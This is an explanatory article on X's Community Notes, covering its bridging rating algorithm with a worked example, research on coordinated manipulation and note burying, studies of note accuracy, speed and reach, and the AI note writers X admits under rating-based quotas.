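predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The overall mean is the same for every rating, and is about 0.17.
- Leniency is high for people who rate most notes Helpful and low for people who rarely do.
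- Helpfulness is the part of a note's appeal that the other terms can't explain.
- The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, mostly between −1 and 1. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers it.

X's algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, giving similar numbers to people who tend to rate the same notes the same way. The resulting scale usually matches the political left and right, though which side gets positive numbers is arbitrary.

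All the values are unknown at the start, so the algorithm fits them together. It looks for the set of values that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum over all ratings of [(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (mean² + leniency² + helpfulness²) + 0.03 × (rater's viewpoint² + note's viewpoint²)]

The first term penalizes bad predictions. The others penalize large values, so the values stay small unless the ratings justify larger ones. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm explains as much as it can through viewpoint before it turns to helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues chose this balance because they valued precision over recall. They thought showing a bad note would harm the project more than leaving out a good one.

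Community Notes uses only the helpfulness value to decide whether to show a note, because the other terms describe the raters more than the note. Lenient raters would rate almost any note as helpful, and a mayor's opponents would do the same for almost any note that embarrassed him.

The algorithm then checks the raters. In the 2022 version, it gave each note a provisional status and dropped raters who had matched that status less than 66% of the time. It judged them only on ratings they had made before they could copy the result. This test and a similar one for people who wrote poor notes removed about half of all raters and ratings. The algorithm then refitted its model to the remaining ratings.

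A note now gets Helpful status if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The 0.40 threshold has not changed since 2022. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors work on Community Notes at X, adds that the threshold rises to 0.50 if many raters tick complaints such as unreliable sources. In some cases a displayed note must also fall below 0.39, instead of 0.40, before it disappears. A note becomes Not Helpful at a helpfulness score of about −0.05. Since November 2025 a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings, after the main model has evaluated them.

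### Two notes with ten Helpful ratings

Two notes on the town's post each have ten ratings, all Helpful. One gives the auditor's figure, and its raters are five of the mayor's supporters and five of his opponents. The other says the mayor wasted the town's money, and all ten of its raters are his opponents. A simple vote count would score the two notes the same.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the algorithm has already estimated each rater's viewpoint and leniency. Opponents have a viewpoint of 0.5, supporters have a viewpoint of −0.5, and everyone has a leniency of 0. After subtracting the overall mean of 0.17, each Helpful rating leaves 0.83 to explain.

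X spreads the penalties evenly over all notes. Laprevotte calculates that each note's helpfulness penalty is 8.97 times the square of its helpfulness, as though every note began with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. The multiplier for viewpoint is a fifth of that, or 1.79.

For the auditor's note, viewpoint is no use as an explanation. A positive value would raise the predictions for opponents but lower them for supporters by the same amount. The best viewpoint is therefore 0, and helpfulness has to explain everything:

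helpfulness = (10 × 0.83) / (10 + 8.97) = 0.44

For the note attacking the mayor, the algorithm can use both terms. The total is smallest when helpfulness is 0.26 and viewpoint is 0.66, which together add 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.59 to each prediction. A helpfulness of 0.59 alone would add the same amount, but the penalty would be about 3.2 instead of 1.4.

| | Attack on the mayor | Auditor's figure |
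|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from opponents | 10 | 5 |
| Helpful ratings from supporters | 0 | 5 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.66 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Status | Needs More Ratings | Helpful |

The attack on the mayor fails both tests, and more praise from the same camp would not get it shown. A thousand such ratings would raise its helpfulness only to 0.37. A milder camp, with a viewpoint of 0.4, could eventually push a note's helpfulness past 0.40, but by then the note's viewpoint would be well outside the limit of 0.5.

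A note needs a certain number of ratings, as well as a certain quality, to reach the threshold. The average rater's leniency is about 0.17, so the raters in this example are a little stricter than average. Ten unanimous ratings from average raters in both camps would give the note only 0.35, and it would need 14 to reach the threshold.

Selvam and colleagues proved that a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's helpfulness score. If an extreme opponent of the mayor, with a viewpoint of 1, rates the note attacking him Not Helpful, its helpfulness rises from 0.264 to 0.275. A Helpful rating from the same person would raise it only to 0.265. The algorithm predicted that this person would like the note, so the rejection makes viewpoint a worse explanation for the note's praise, and the algorithm attributes more of that praise to helpfulness. The effect is small here and requires raters bunched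 on one side, but it is a flaw in a rule meant to reward approval.

### How would a group publish a bad note?

Accounts with similar viewpoints can't get a note published by themselves, so a group trying to do so needs accounts that appear to disagree. Selvam and colleagues worked out how to create them. Each account first rates existing notes as a person with the desired viewpoint would. The group can estimate those ratings because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, users' ratings. Once the accounts appear to hold a range of viewpoints, they all rate the target note Helpful.

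In a simulation on real data, 100 fake accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers calculated that, among undecided notes with at least ten ratings and below-median helpfulness, as many as 10.7% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings each. None of the notes that raters had firmly rejected could have crossed it with so few. The researchers estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten prepaid phone numbers.

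These figures apply to the formula alone, and X also uses other defences. A note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale to get Helpful status. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. The four-rating rule adds little protection against fake accounts already placed on both sides of the scale. Detecting groups is more useful, because a group that reuses its accounts becomes easier to detect each time.

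X added a stronger defence as a result of this research. It asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes, calculates a separate score from their ratings, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asks 1% of them, the attacker needs 100 times as many accounts and the cost rises from $30 to about $3,000. That would deter a prankster but probably not a government.

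The rules on who may write notes matter less here, because a group that wants someone else's note shown or hidden only needs to rate it. People must earn the right to write notes, and an AI note writer must submit 50 test notes that pass automatic checks before contributors see its work.

### Why is it easier to bury a note?

Raters can get a note hidden without disguising which camp they belong to. If two of the mayor's opponents rate the auditor's note Not Helpful, its helpfulness falls from 0.44 to 0.385, and it is no longer shown. The old 84% rule would have hidden it too, but bridging does protect notes with more ratings. A note with 25 Helpful ratings from each camp has a helpfulness of 0.70, and ten Not Helpful ratings from one camp would lower it only to 0.59. Under the old rule, those ten ratings would have hidden the note.

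Many displayed notes have much less to spare. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, the median helpfulness of the notes X published was 0.416. He tested 10,000 undecided notes and 10,000 published ones to see how many a group of established accounts could flip:

| Accounts in the group | Undecided notes published | Published notes buried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
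| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

His reconstruction only approximates X's main model and leaves out several defences, so the real percentages are probably lower. But the gap between publishing and burying notes is too wide to be due to these differences alone. Most of the defences X describes also guard against bad notes appearing, and only a few, such as dropping the ratings of accounts that act together, help keep a good note up.

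The two risks are hard to reduce together. Laprevotte proposes that X also publish any note whose support is stronger, on eight measures, than that of at least five previously published notes, even if one more person rejects it. With this rule, one established account could bury 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%, but five accounts could publish 17.7% of undecided notes instead of 4.0%. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, suggest giving better raters more weight, since the current model treats all raters equally after adjusting for viewpoint.

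The check on raters can also break down. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated raters, some of whom deliberately rejected notes they thought good enough to publish. The check removed most of these bad raters until they reached about 12% of the total. Above that share, they shifted the consensus and the check no longer detected them. Bad raters making up 20% of the total could suppress all of one side's notes without affecting the other side's. With a polarised crowd, 5% could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

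X's data had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 people. A takeover of the whole system on this scale seems unlikely, but a few raters at the right post are enough to bury one note.

### Have groups done it?

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They rejected 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They also wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high share of the corrective notes lost Helpful status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and found their objections were sometimes correct.

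Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that the owner of a conspiracy channel on Telegram asked the channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to reject a note on one of its posts, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note had reached Helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

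The right has made accusations too. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, alleged that volunteers for Kamala Harris's campaign were organising on the chat service Discord to block notes. It attributed this aim to a user of the campaign's server, which is at most evidence of intent.

These groups' effect is hard to measure because notes often disappear without any known campaign. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs followed 43,782 displayed notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost Helpful status (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026). Notes about politics and notes on posts by prominent users were more likely to lose it, so Indicator's 84 tweets would have lost notes at an above-average rate even without a campaign.

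Showing a note changes who rates it and how. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings rose by 39% when a note appeared. People who usually agreed with its author became more positive, and people who usually disagreed became more negative. This second group gave only 8% of the ratings in the hours around display. When the researchers reran the algorithm without those ratings, scores rose the most for notes that had stopped being shown.

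Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of partisan rating than because of poor quality. Their test is partly circular, since removing a note's harshest critics will raise its score whatever the critics' reasons. But those critics were also hard on notes that cited reliable sources, which supports the conclusion. The researchers accept that they can't distinguish coordination from ordinary disagreement in their data. The algorithm can't fully distinguish them either, because ten opponents who independently dislike a note give the same ratings as ten who planned it.

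People outside X can study this only because the data is open. The data helps attackers estimate viewpoints, but it also let Selvam and colleagues find the weakness, and X fixed part of it before they published their findings. Because the data is released after a 48-hour delay, outsiders usually discover a campaign after most people have seen the post.

### Agreement and truth

The algorithm measures whether people with different viewpoints rate the note helpful, which is also how X describes the rule to its users. It doesn't check facts or use the contents of the auditor's report, the town's post or even the note.

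Agreement can still be good evidence of truth. The mayor's supporters want the bridge to have been cheap, and his opponents want it to have been expensive. If both accept that it cost $52 million, loyalty can't explain their agreement, and the most likely reason is that the source is convincing. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, although medicine has more widely accepted sources than most political disputes do.

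Wojcik and colleagues tested whether bridging chose better notes than voting. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the old 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, and people who saw notes chosen by the new bridging algorithm were 41% less likely. Republicans also rated the new selection about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about 3.

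However, the survey used only 38 notes, and the researchers also used it to choose the best algorithm, which tends to overstate that algorithm's effect. In a second survey with new notes, the effect was 26%. Some of the drop may be because the second survey included notes below the display threshold. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the 84% rule. A note that persuades readers to doubt a misleading tweet is also not necessarily accurate.

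The two camps can agree on a note that isn't accurate. They may share a mistake, so if the auditor had left out the cost of the land and nobody noticed, everyone could approve the wrong figure. Raters may also reward something other than accuracy. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes used for debate or opinion were disproportionately likely to be marked helpful.

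The more common failure is probably that a true note stays hidden because one camp rejects it. The mayor's supporters can believe the auditor and still rate the note Not Helpful because it embarrasses him. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm left 30 to 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when all the raters were honest and unpolarised. When every simulated rater rated every note, it left only about 1% unpublished, so a large part of the loss comes from too few ratings.

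The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, calls this a "paradox of consensus". ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) argues that people may trust the notes partly because they avoid the most controversial subjects, and that showing more notes could erode this trust. If that is right, X can't simply lower the threshold to catch more false political claims.

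A single viewpoint scale also fits some places badly. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines whether the algorithm overlooks a second kind of disagreement, and points out that a small language community may never supply raters from both sides. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second dimension in 2022, but it barely improved the predictions. Selvam and colleagues, with far more data, still prefer a single dimension, because extra ones might pick up differences in tone or humour and lead the algorithm to reward notes for bridging those.

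A note can therefore be rated Needs More Ratings because it is wrong, because too few people have rated it, or because the two camps disagree about it. In each case, a reader of the town's post sees no note.

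## How much does Community Notes catch, and how fast?

Community Notes depends on its raters' judgement, and most raters are not experts on the posts they see. An experiment with news articles suggests that small groups of ordinary people judge accuracy fairly well. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headlines and opening lines.

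The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. They all chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 9%. The average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When politically balanced groups of laypeople could see who had published each article, the correlation between their average scores and the fact-checkers' average was 0.58 for groups of 8 and 0.66 for groups of 22.

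This comparison overstates how well the crowd did, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with each of the others' would have correlated at about 0.72 with their average. So 22 laypeople did slightly worse than one professional, though they saw only a headline and cost about $0.90 per article, according to MIT News. They did best on articles where the professionals were unanimous.

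Allen and colleagues tested the crowd under more favourable conditions than X provides. They assigned articles at random, while contributors on X mostly choose which notes to rate and can arrive in organised groups. Raters on X do have the advantage that a note normally links to its evidence.

### Are the notes accurate?

A 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA found 97% of vaccine notes entirely accurate. The researchers drew a random sample of 205 notes on Covid-19 vaccines from the year after the worldwide launch in December 2022, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 2% of the notes partly accurate and 0.5%, a single note, wrong. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and another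 44% cited moderately credible ones, such as news stories and fact-checking sites.

The notes had very high precision, but they mostly corrected obvious falsehoods. Vaccine notes made up only 1.4% of the 45,783 notes in the researchers' data. Davey Smith, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* that notes reached only a fraction of the posts spreading vaccine misinformation.

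Notes that never reach Helpful status can also do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. People shared screenshots of the note, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it for a tweet he later deleted.

### What happens after a note appears?

Almost any post is reposted less as it ages, so a drop in reposts after a note appears doesn't prove that the note caused it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 that had a proposed note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose notes X never displayed, weighting them so that their combined history of views, likes, replies and reposts matched the noted post's until the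 note appeared. They attributed any later difference to the note.

From then on, noted posts got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than comparison posts, but only 22% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views. The notes mainly made people less willing to endorse a post publicly, while nearly as many people still saw it.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, studied 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each noted post with a similar one that had no displayed note, and found that a note reduced reposts by 61% over roughly the next 12 hours. The gap between 46% and 61% is mostly due to the different dates studied. An earlier version of this work found a reduction of 46 to 55% for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, and the effect grew as the programme matured.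 The effect was weaker for political posts and for accounts with many followers.

Users were also more likely to delete their posts when a note was displayed. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), the preprint of the same study, gives deletion rates of 17.3% for posts with displayed notes and 9.8% for the others.

Both studies compare posts whose notes succeeded with posts whose notes failed, and the second group may have been less clearly false. Slaughter and colleagues checked for this by limiting the second group to posts whose notes had nearly succeeded, and the results barely changed.

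### Why do late notes change so little?

The average noted post in Slaughter and colleagues' data would have had about 2,234 reposts without its note, and it had 1,975. The 259 missing reposts are 46% of the roughly 560 that would have come after the note. The other 1,670 or so, three quarters of the total, had come before it. Over a post's whole life, the note therefore prevented only 11.6% of reposts. The researchers also divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took:

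| Time from post to note | Reposts prevented after the note | Reposts prevented over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Among the posts that took longest to get a note, views after the note were 13.6% higher than in the comparison and replies were 27% higher, so a very late note may draw attention to a forgotten post.

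Chuai and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger sample. Posts received half of their reposts within 6.25 hours on average, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, and notes reduced total reposts by 14.9%. The researchers estimated that the reduction would have been 52% if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), had found no evidence that the launch of notes cut engagement with misinformation. It compared tweets from before and after Twitter began showing notes to all American users in October 2022, and to the rest of the world that December. After the American launch, misleading tweets with Helpful notes had 35.5% fewer retweets than the trend in other misleading tweets would have predicted. But tweets that contributors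 had described as not misleading, which never displayed a note, had 39.5% fewer retweets on the same comparison, so something other than the notes was probably reducing retweets.

Both findings can be true, because the launch study measured a tweet's total retweets and the later ones mainly measured reposts after the note. At the time of the launch study, notes took more than two days on average to appear, when few retweets were left to prevent. The study was also too imprecise to detect a small effect. Comparing noted tweets with the not-misleading ones, it estimated 17% fewer retweets, with a 95% interval from about 41% fewer to 17% more. A true reduction of 12% is well within that range.

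Notes have become faster since then, but ISD reported in 2025 that the median delay was still more than 15 hours, and that notes struggled to keep up with false claims during disasters and political violence. Ordinary replies are much quicker. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts had a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes took 24 hours on average. But replies don't need approval, so readers have no sign that a reply is more reliable than the post it disputes.

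Once a note is rated Helpful, X can automatically add it to other posts that contain the same image or link, so those posts don't have to wait for their own notes. This is a simple form of claim matching.

### How many misleading posts get a note?

Most notes never appear. In *Briefing* (2026), written with two Indicator journalists, DiResta reported in October that 88% of all notes were stuck at Needs More Ratings, a share that had been fairly stable for three years. Similarly, R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that X displayed 8.9% of human-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026.

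A shortage of raters explains about half of the backlog. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for Helpful status. If that share still held in October, about 48 of every 100 notes had too few ratings and another 40 had enough ratings but no agreement. More raters would help the first group, but perhaps not by much, because only 10.4% of human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a decision became Helpful and 9.0% became Not Helpful.

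Coverage is the share of misleading posts that show a note. It differs from the share of notes that appear because some notes deserve to stay hidden, several may compete on one post, and many misleading posts never attract one. Measuring coverage requires a list of misleading posts from another source. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* used posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found that 20.5% of those on X had a note. AFP tends to check prominent posts, which also attract raters, so coverage of obscure posts is probably lower.

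By a rough estimate, Community Notes prevents about 3% of all reposts of misleading posts. This assumes that a fifth of misleading posts get a note and that each note prevents 14.9% of a post's reposts. If all those notes appeared within two hours, the figure would be about 11%. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because posts with notes spread more widely than posts without them. Both figures also leave out people who saw a note and stopped believing the post.

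### 24,000 votes in Los Angeles

Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star with conservative support, ran for mayor of Los Angeles in the primary of 2 June 2026. As the count went on, he fell from second place to third, which would keep him out of the November run-off. Posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 newly counted votes included none for him.

In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) traced the claim to the Associated Press's automated results feed, which added new votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added those for the group that included Pratt. Someone took a screenshot in between. Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump administration official, reviewed the county's public records and called the claim false.

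DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one notes refuted the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, and eight supported it. None of the 60 reached Helpful status. According to NoteTracker, a research tool that separates notes with too few ratings from notes whose raters disagree, raters disagreed about nearly all of them.

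This is one case, and DiResta wrote about it because the system had failed. Ratings also don't include people's reasons, so some raters may have objected to a note's wording. But it is unlikely that all 51 correct notes were badly worded, and more likely that one camp rejected them. DiResta adds that the people who rate a note are mostly those who saw the post, so the raters may have been a poor mix of the two camps to begin with. Automatic copying of notes didn't help either, because there was no Helpful note to copy onto other posts with the screenshot.

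People also had stronger incentives to spread the claim than to correct it. Some influencers alleged fraud in posts sponsored by the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026). X's note writers and raters are unpaid.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have all adopted similar systems. TikTok began testing its version, Footnotes, in 2025. Meta also ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, people need approval to write notes, but anyone can rate them, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. In September 2025, Meta said contributors had written 15,000 notes and it had published about 6% of them.

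The American midterms of November 2026 were the first national vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the election. He used an AI model to sort them by subject, and agreed with 90% of its choices in a sample he checked by hand. A quarter of the notes, 1,669, were about American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact-checks.

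Meta published about 240 notes a day, and told Indicator that it was labelling twice as many posts as under the old fact-checking programme. Yet Indicator found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked, compared with 20.5% on X. Both can be true if Meta's volunteers mostly annotate posts that fact-checkers would not have chosen. The fact-checked posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

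Outsiders can't look much further, because Meta, unlike X, releases only the notes it displays.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. According to the Buenos Aires Times article *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, had warned in March that notes were not an adequate replacement for professional fact-checking outside the United States. The board was especially concerned about polarised countries and tense elections.

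### Can notes replace fact-checkers?

LatamChequea (2025), a network of 48 fact-checking organisations in 21 countries, told the Board that it welcomed notes as a complement to professional checks but not as a substitute. Fact-checkers have an interest in saying this, but volunteers do rely on their work. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X and have the opposite interest, cite two studies of this reliance. One found that notes on already documented false claims were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. The other found that notes appeared faster than professional fact-checks but tended to build on them when a false claim was common.

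Note writers often rely on other people to find out what happened. DiResta has since built an AI note writer for election rumours. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) explains that state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors, so her program has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers and fewer remain, notes may become slower and less well sourced, though nobody has measured this yet.

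Notes can add trust. Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, and a correction approved by people from both camps is harder to dismiss. But requiring that approval also kept the corrections off the Pratt posts. Professional fact-checkers don't need approval from people who dislike their conclusions. DiResta thinks Twitter would probably have labelled those posts in 2020, and a platform that used both methods could still have linked to a fact-check while its raters were deadlocked. Many people who believed the count was rigged would have ignored the link, but some of those 25 million views must have come from people who were undecided.

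## What changed when AI began writing the notes?

Many misleading posts on X never get a Community Note, and the notes that do appear are often late. More writers might help with both problems. In the summer of 2025, X announced that programs could write notes too, and on 2 September it accepted the first AI note writer, which drafts and submits notes for people to rate. X said "Humans still in charge", but Indicator thought the company's insistence on this was a reason to doubt it.

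Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by mid-November one of the programs, under the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, had written 1,143 notes, more than any other contributor. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that by September X was displaying 86% more notes a day than a year earlier.

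### Earning the right to submit

X has an interface that lets developers' programs fetch posts that may need a note, score a draft, submit or delete a note, and look up its ratings. Raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note.

A new program starts in a test mode, where contributors can't see its notes. X checks its 50 latest notes. At least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass an automatic check for abuse. X also scores each note with ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on raters' past decisions to predict whether raters will think the note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth. These are low bars, and a link can pass the check even if the page doesn't support the note.

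Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published a note. Only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 13 never submitted 50 test notes, and 15 passed but published nothing.

After that, a daily quota depends on the program's success:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted

X uses the better of two hit rates, one for the last 100 notes and one for the last 14 days. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a program isn't penalized for notes that few people rated.

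| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises in a straight line between these points. If 30 of a program's 200 counted notes are Helpful and four are Not Helpful, its hit rate is 13% and it may submit 140 notes a day. X cuts the quota to two notes a day if raters reject eight of a program's last ten decided notes. Human writers face no such rule, but their hit rate on notes with enough ratings is 1.4%, which would give a program the minimum of five notes a day.

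Which posts a program can see also depends on its success. X sorts posts into four feeds by how many users have asked for a note or shown doubt in other ways, such as asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. A post enters the largest feed first and moves to smaller ones as more users question it. The largest feed has about 24,400 posts a day and the smallest about 430. New programs get only the smallest feed, where the median post is ten hours old, compared with three hours in the largest. By ten hours, a post has usually done most of its spreading. To use the largest feed, a program needs at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones in the last 90 days.

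### Inside X's Community Writer

The AI that writes the most notes is X's own Community Writer. X has published its code, and it uses the same interface and quotas as everyone else's programs. Suppose several people ask Grok whether the town's bridge really cost $40 million, and the town's post enters the largest feed.

1. **Choose.** A model predicts whether the post will end up with a Helpful note, using its text, its reach and its author's record. In June 2026 this model discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed. It also lost about a quarter of the posts there on which human writers had earned a Helpful note.
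2. **Draft.** Two versions of Grok search the Web and X for evidence. One follows detailed instructions, and the other has had extra training on Community Notes data. Each can write up to three notes, or decline if the post seems sound or the sources are too thin. ClaimOpinion picks the best note from each.
3. **Reject.** One model predicts whether raters would find the draft helpful. Another compares it with the program's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. A third looks at screenshots of the post and the cited pages, so a note saying that a photograph is old must link to that same photograph.
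4. **Submit.** If both drafts survive, the program submits the one from the specially trained model and, on a random 10% of posts, may submit the other too. It may try a revised note after one hour and again after three if the original hasn't reached Helpful status.
5. **Delete.** Once a note has three ratings, another model estimates every minute whether it still has a chance, and the program deletes it if not. The deleted note still counts against the quota, but it takes up no more of the raters' time.

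X froze the program's design from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure it. The table counts a post once for each attempt the program made on it.

| Source of the post | Drafted | Submitted | Helpful | Helpful share of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feed | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 | 10.5% |
| Second feed | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 | 7.9% |
| Third feed | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 | 9.6% |
| Largest feed | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 | 10.5% |
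| Second try after 45 minutes | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 | 5.2% |
| Revision of an earlier note | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 | 5.7% |
| Total | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 | 9.1% |

The program submitted about one draft in six, and raters approved about one submission in eleven. The success rate hardly differed between the smallest and largest feeds because X set stricter thresholds for the larger ones. Revisions made up 15% of the drafts but only 2% of the Helpful notes.

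### Why are ratings the scarce input?

The Community Writer could have submitted all its drafts if the quota had allowed it, but people could not have rated them all. In data that R Street collected from September 2025 to March 2026, the average AI note received about 55 ratings. At that rate, 240,000 drafts would have needed about 13 million ratings. Contributors were supplying roughly 4.6 million every four weeks across human and AI notes.

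Raters are volunteers, and R Street estimates that each rating takes perhaps a minute and a half, which covers reading the post, the note and its sources. A faster model doesn't shorten that time, and any extra note competes with the others for the same raters.

This is why the Community Writer rejects and deletes so much. It produced 52% of all Helpful notes in June with 22% of all ratings, so other writers used nearly four times as many ratings per Helpful note. Much of this difference comes from deleting failures early, which human writers could also do. Its 9.1% success rate is about the same as human writers'.

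R Street argues that directing raters to writers with good records would nearly double the number of AI notes displayed. In its data, 7,040 AI notes were waiting for ratings. Of the AI notes that had received a decision, 88.8% were Helpful, so R Street projected about 6,200 more Helpful notes if raters rated all the waiting notes.

The projection is much too high, because the 88.8% leaves out every note on which raters were split. R Street counted about 15,500 AI notes that had plenty of ratings but too little agreement across the two camps. Including them, only 26% of the AI notes with enough ratings were Helpful. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 7,040 waiting notes would become Helpful. More ratings would still be useful, but more than two thirds of the undecided AI notes lacked agreement across the camps, which more ratings might not fix.

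### Do people rate AI notes more highly?

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the best independent test. The two MIT researchers built their own AI note writer, published 1,614 of its notes from November 2025 to January 2026, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings by real contributors. Earlier studies had mostly asked paid participants to judge notes.

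X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for the AI notes. The bridging algorithm gives a late note a lower score because it has fewer ratings, even if it is just as good.

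Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, while allowing for differences between raters and between notes. The advantage of an AI note depended on the rater's viewpoint v, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

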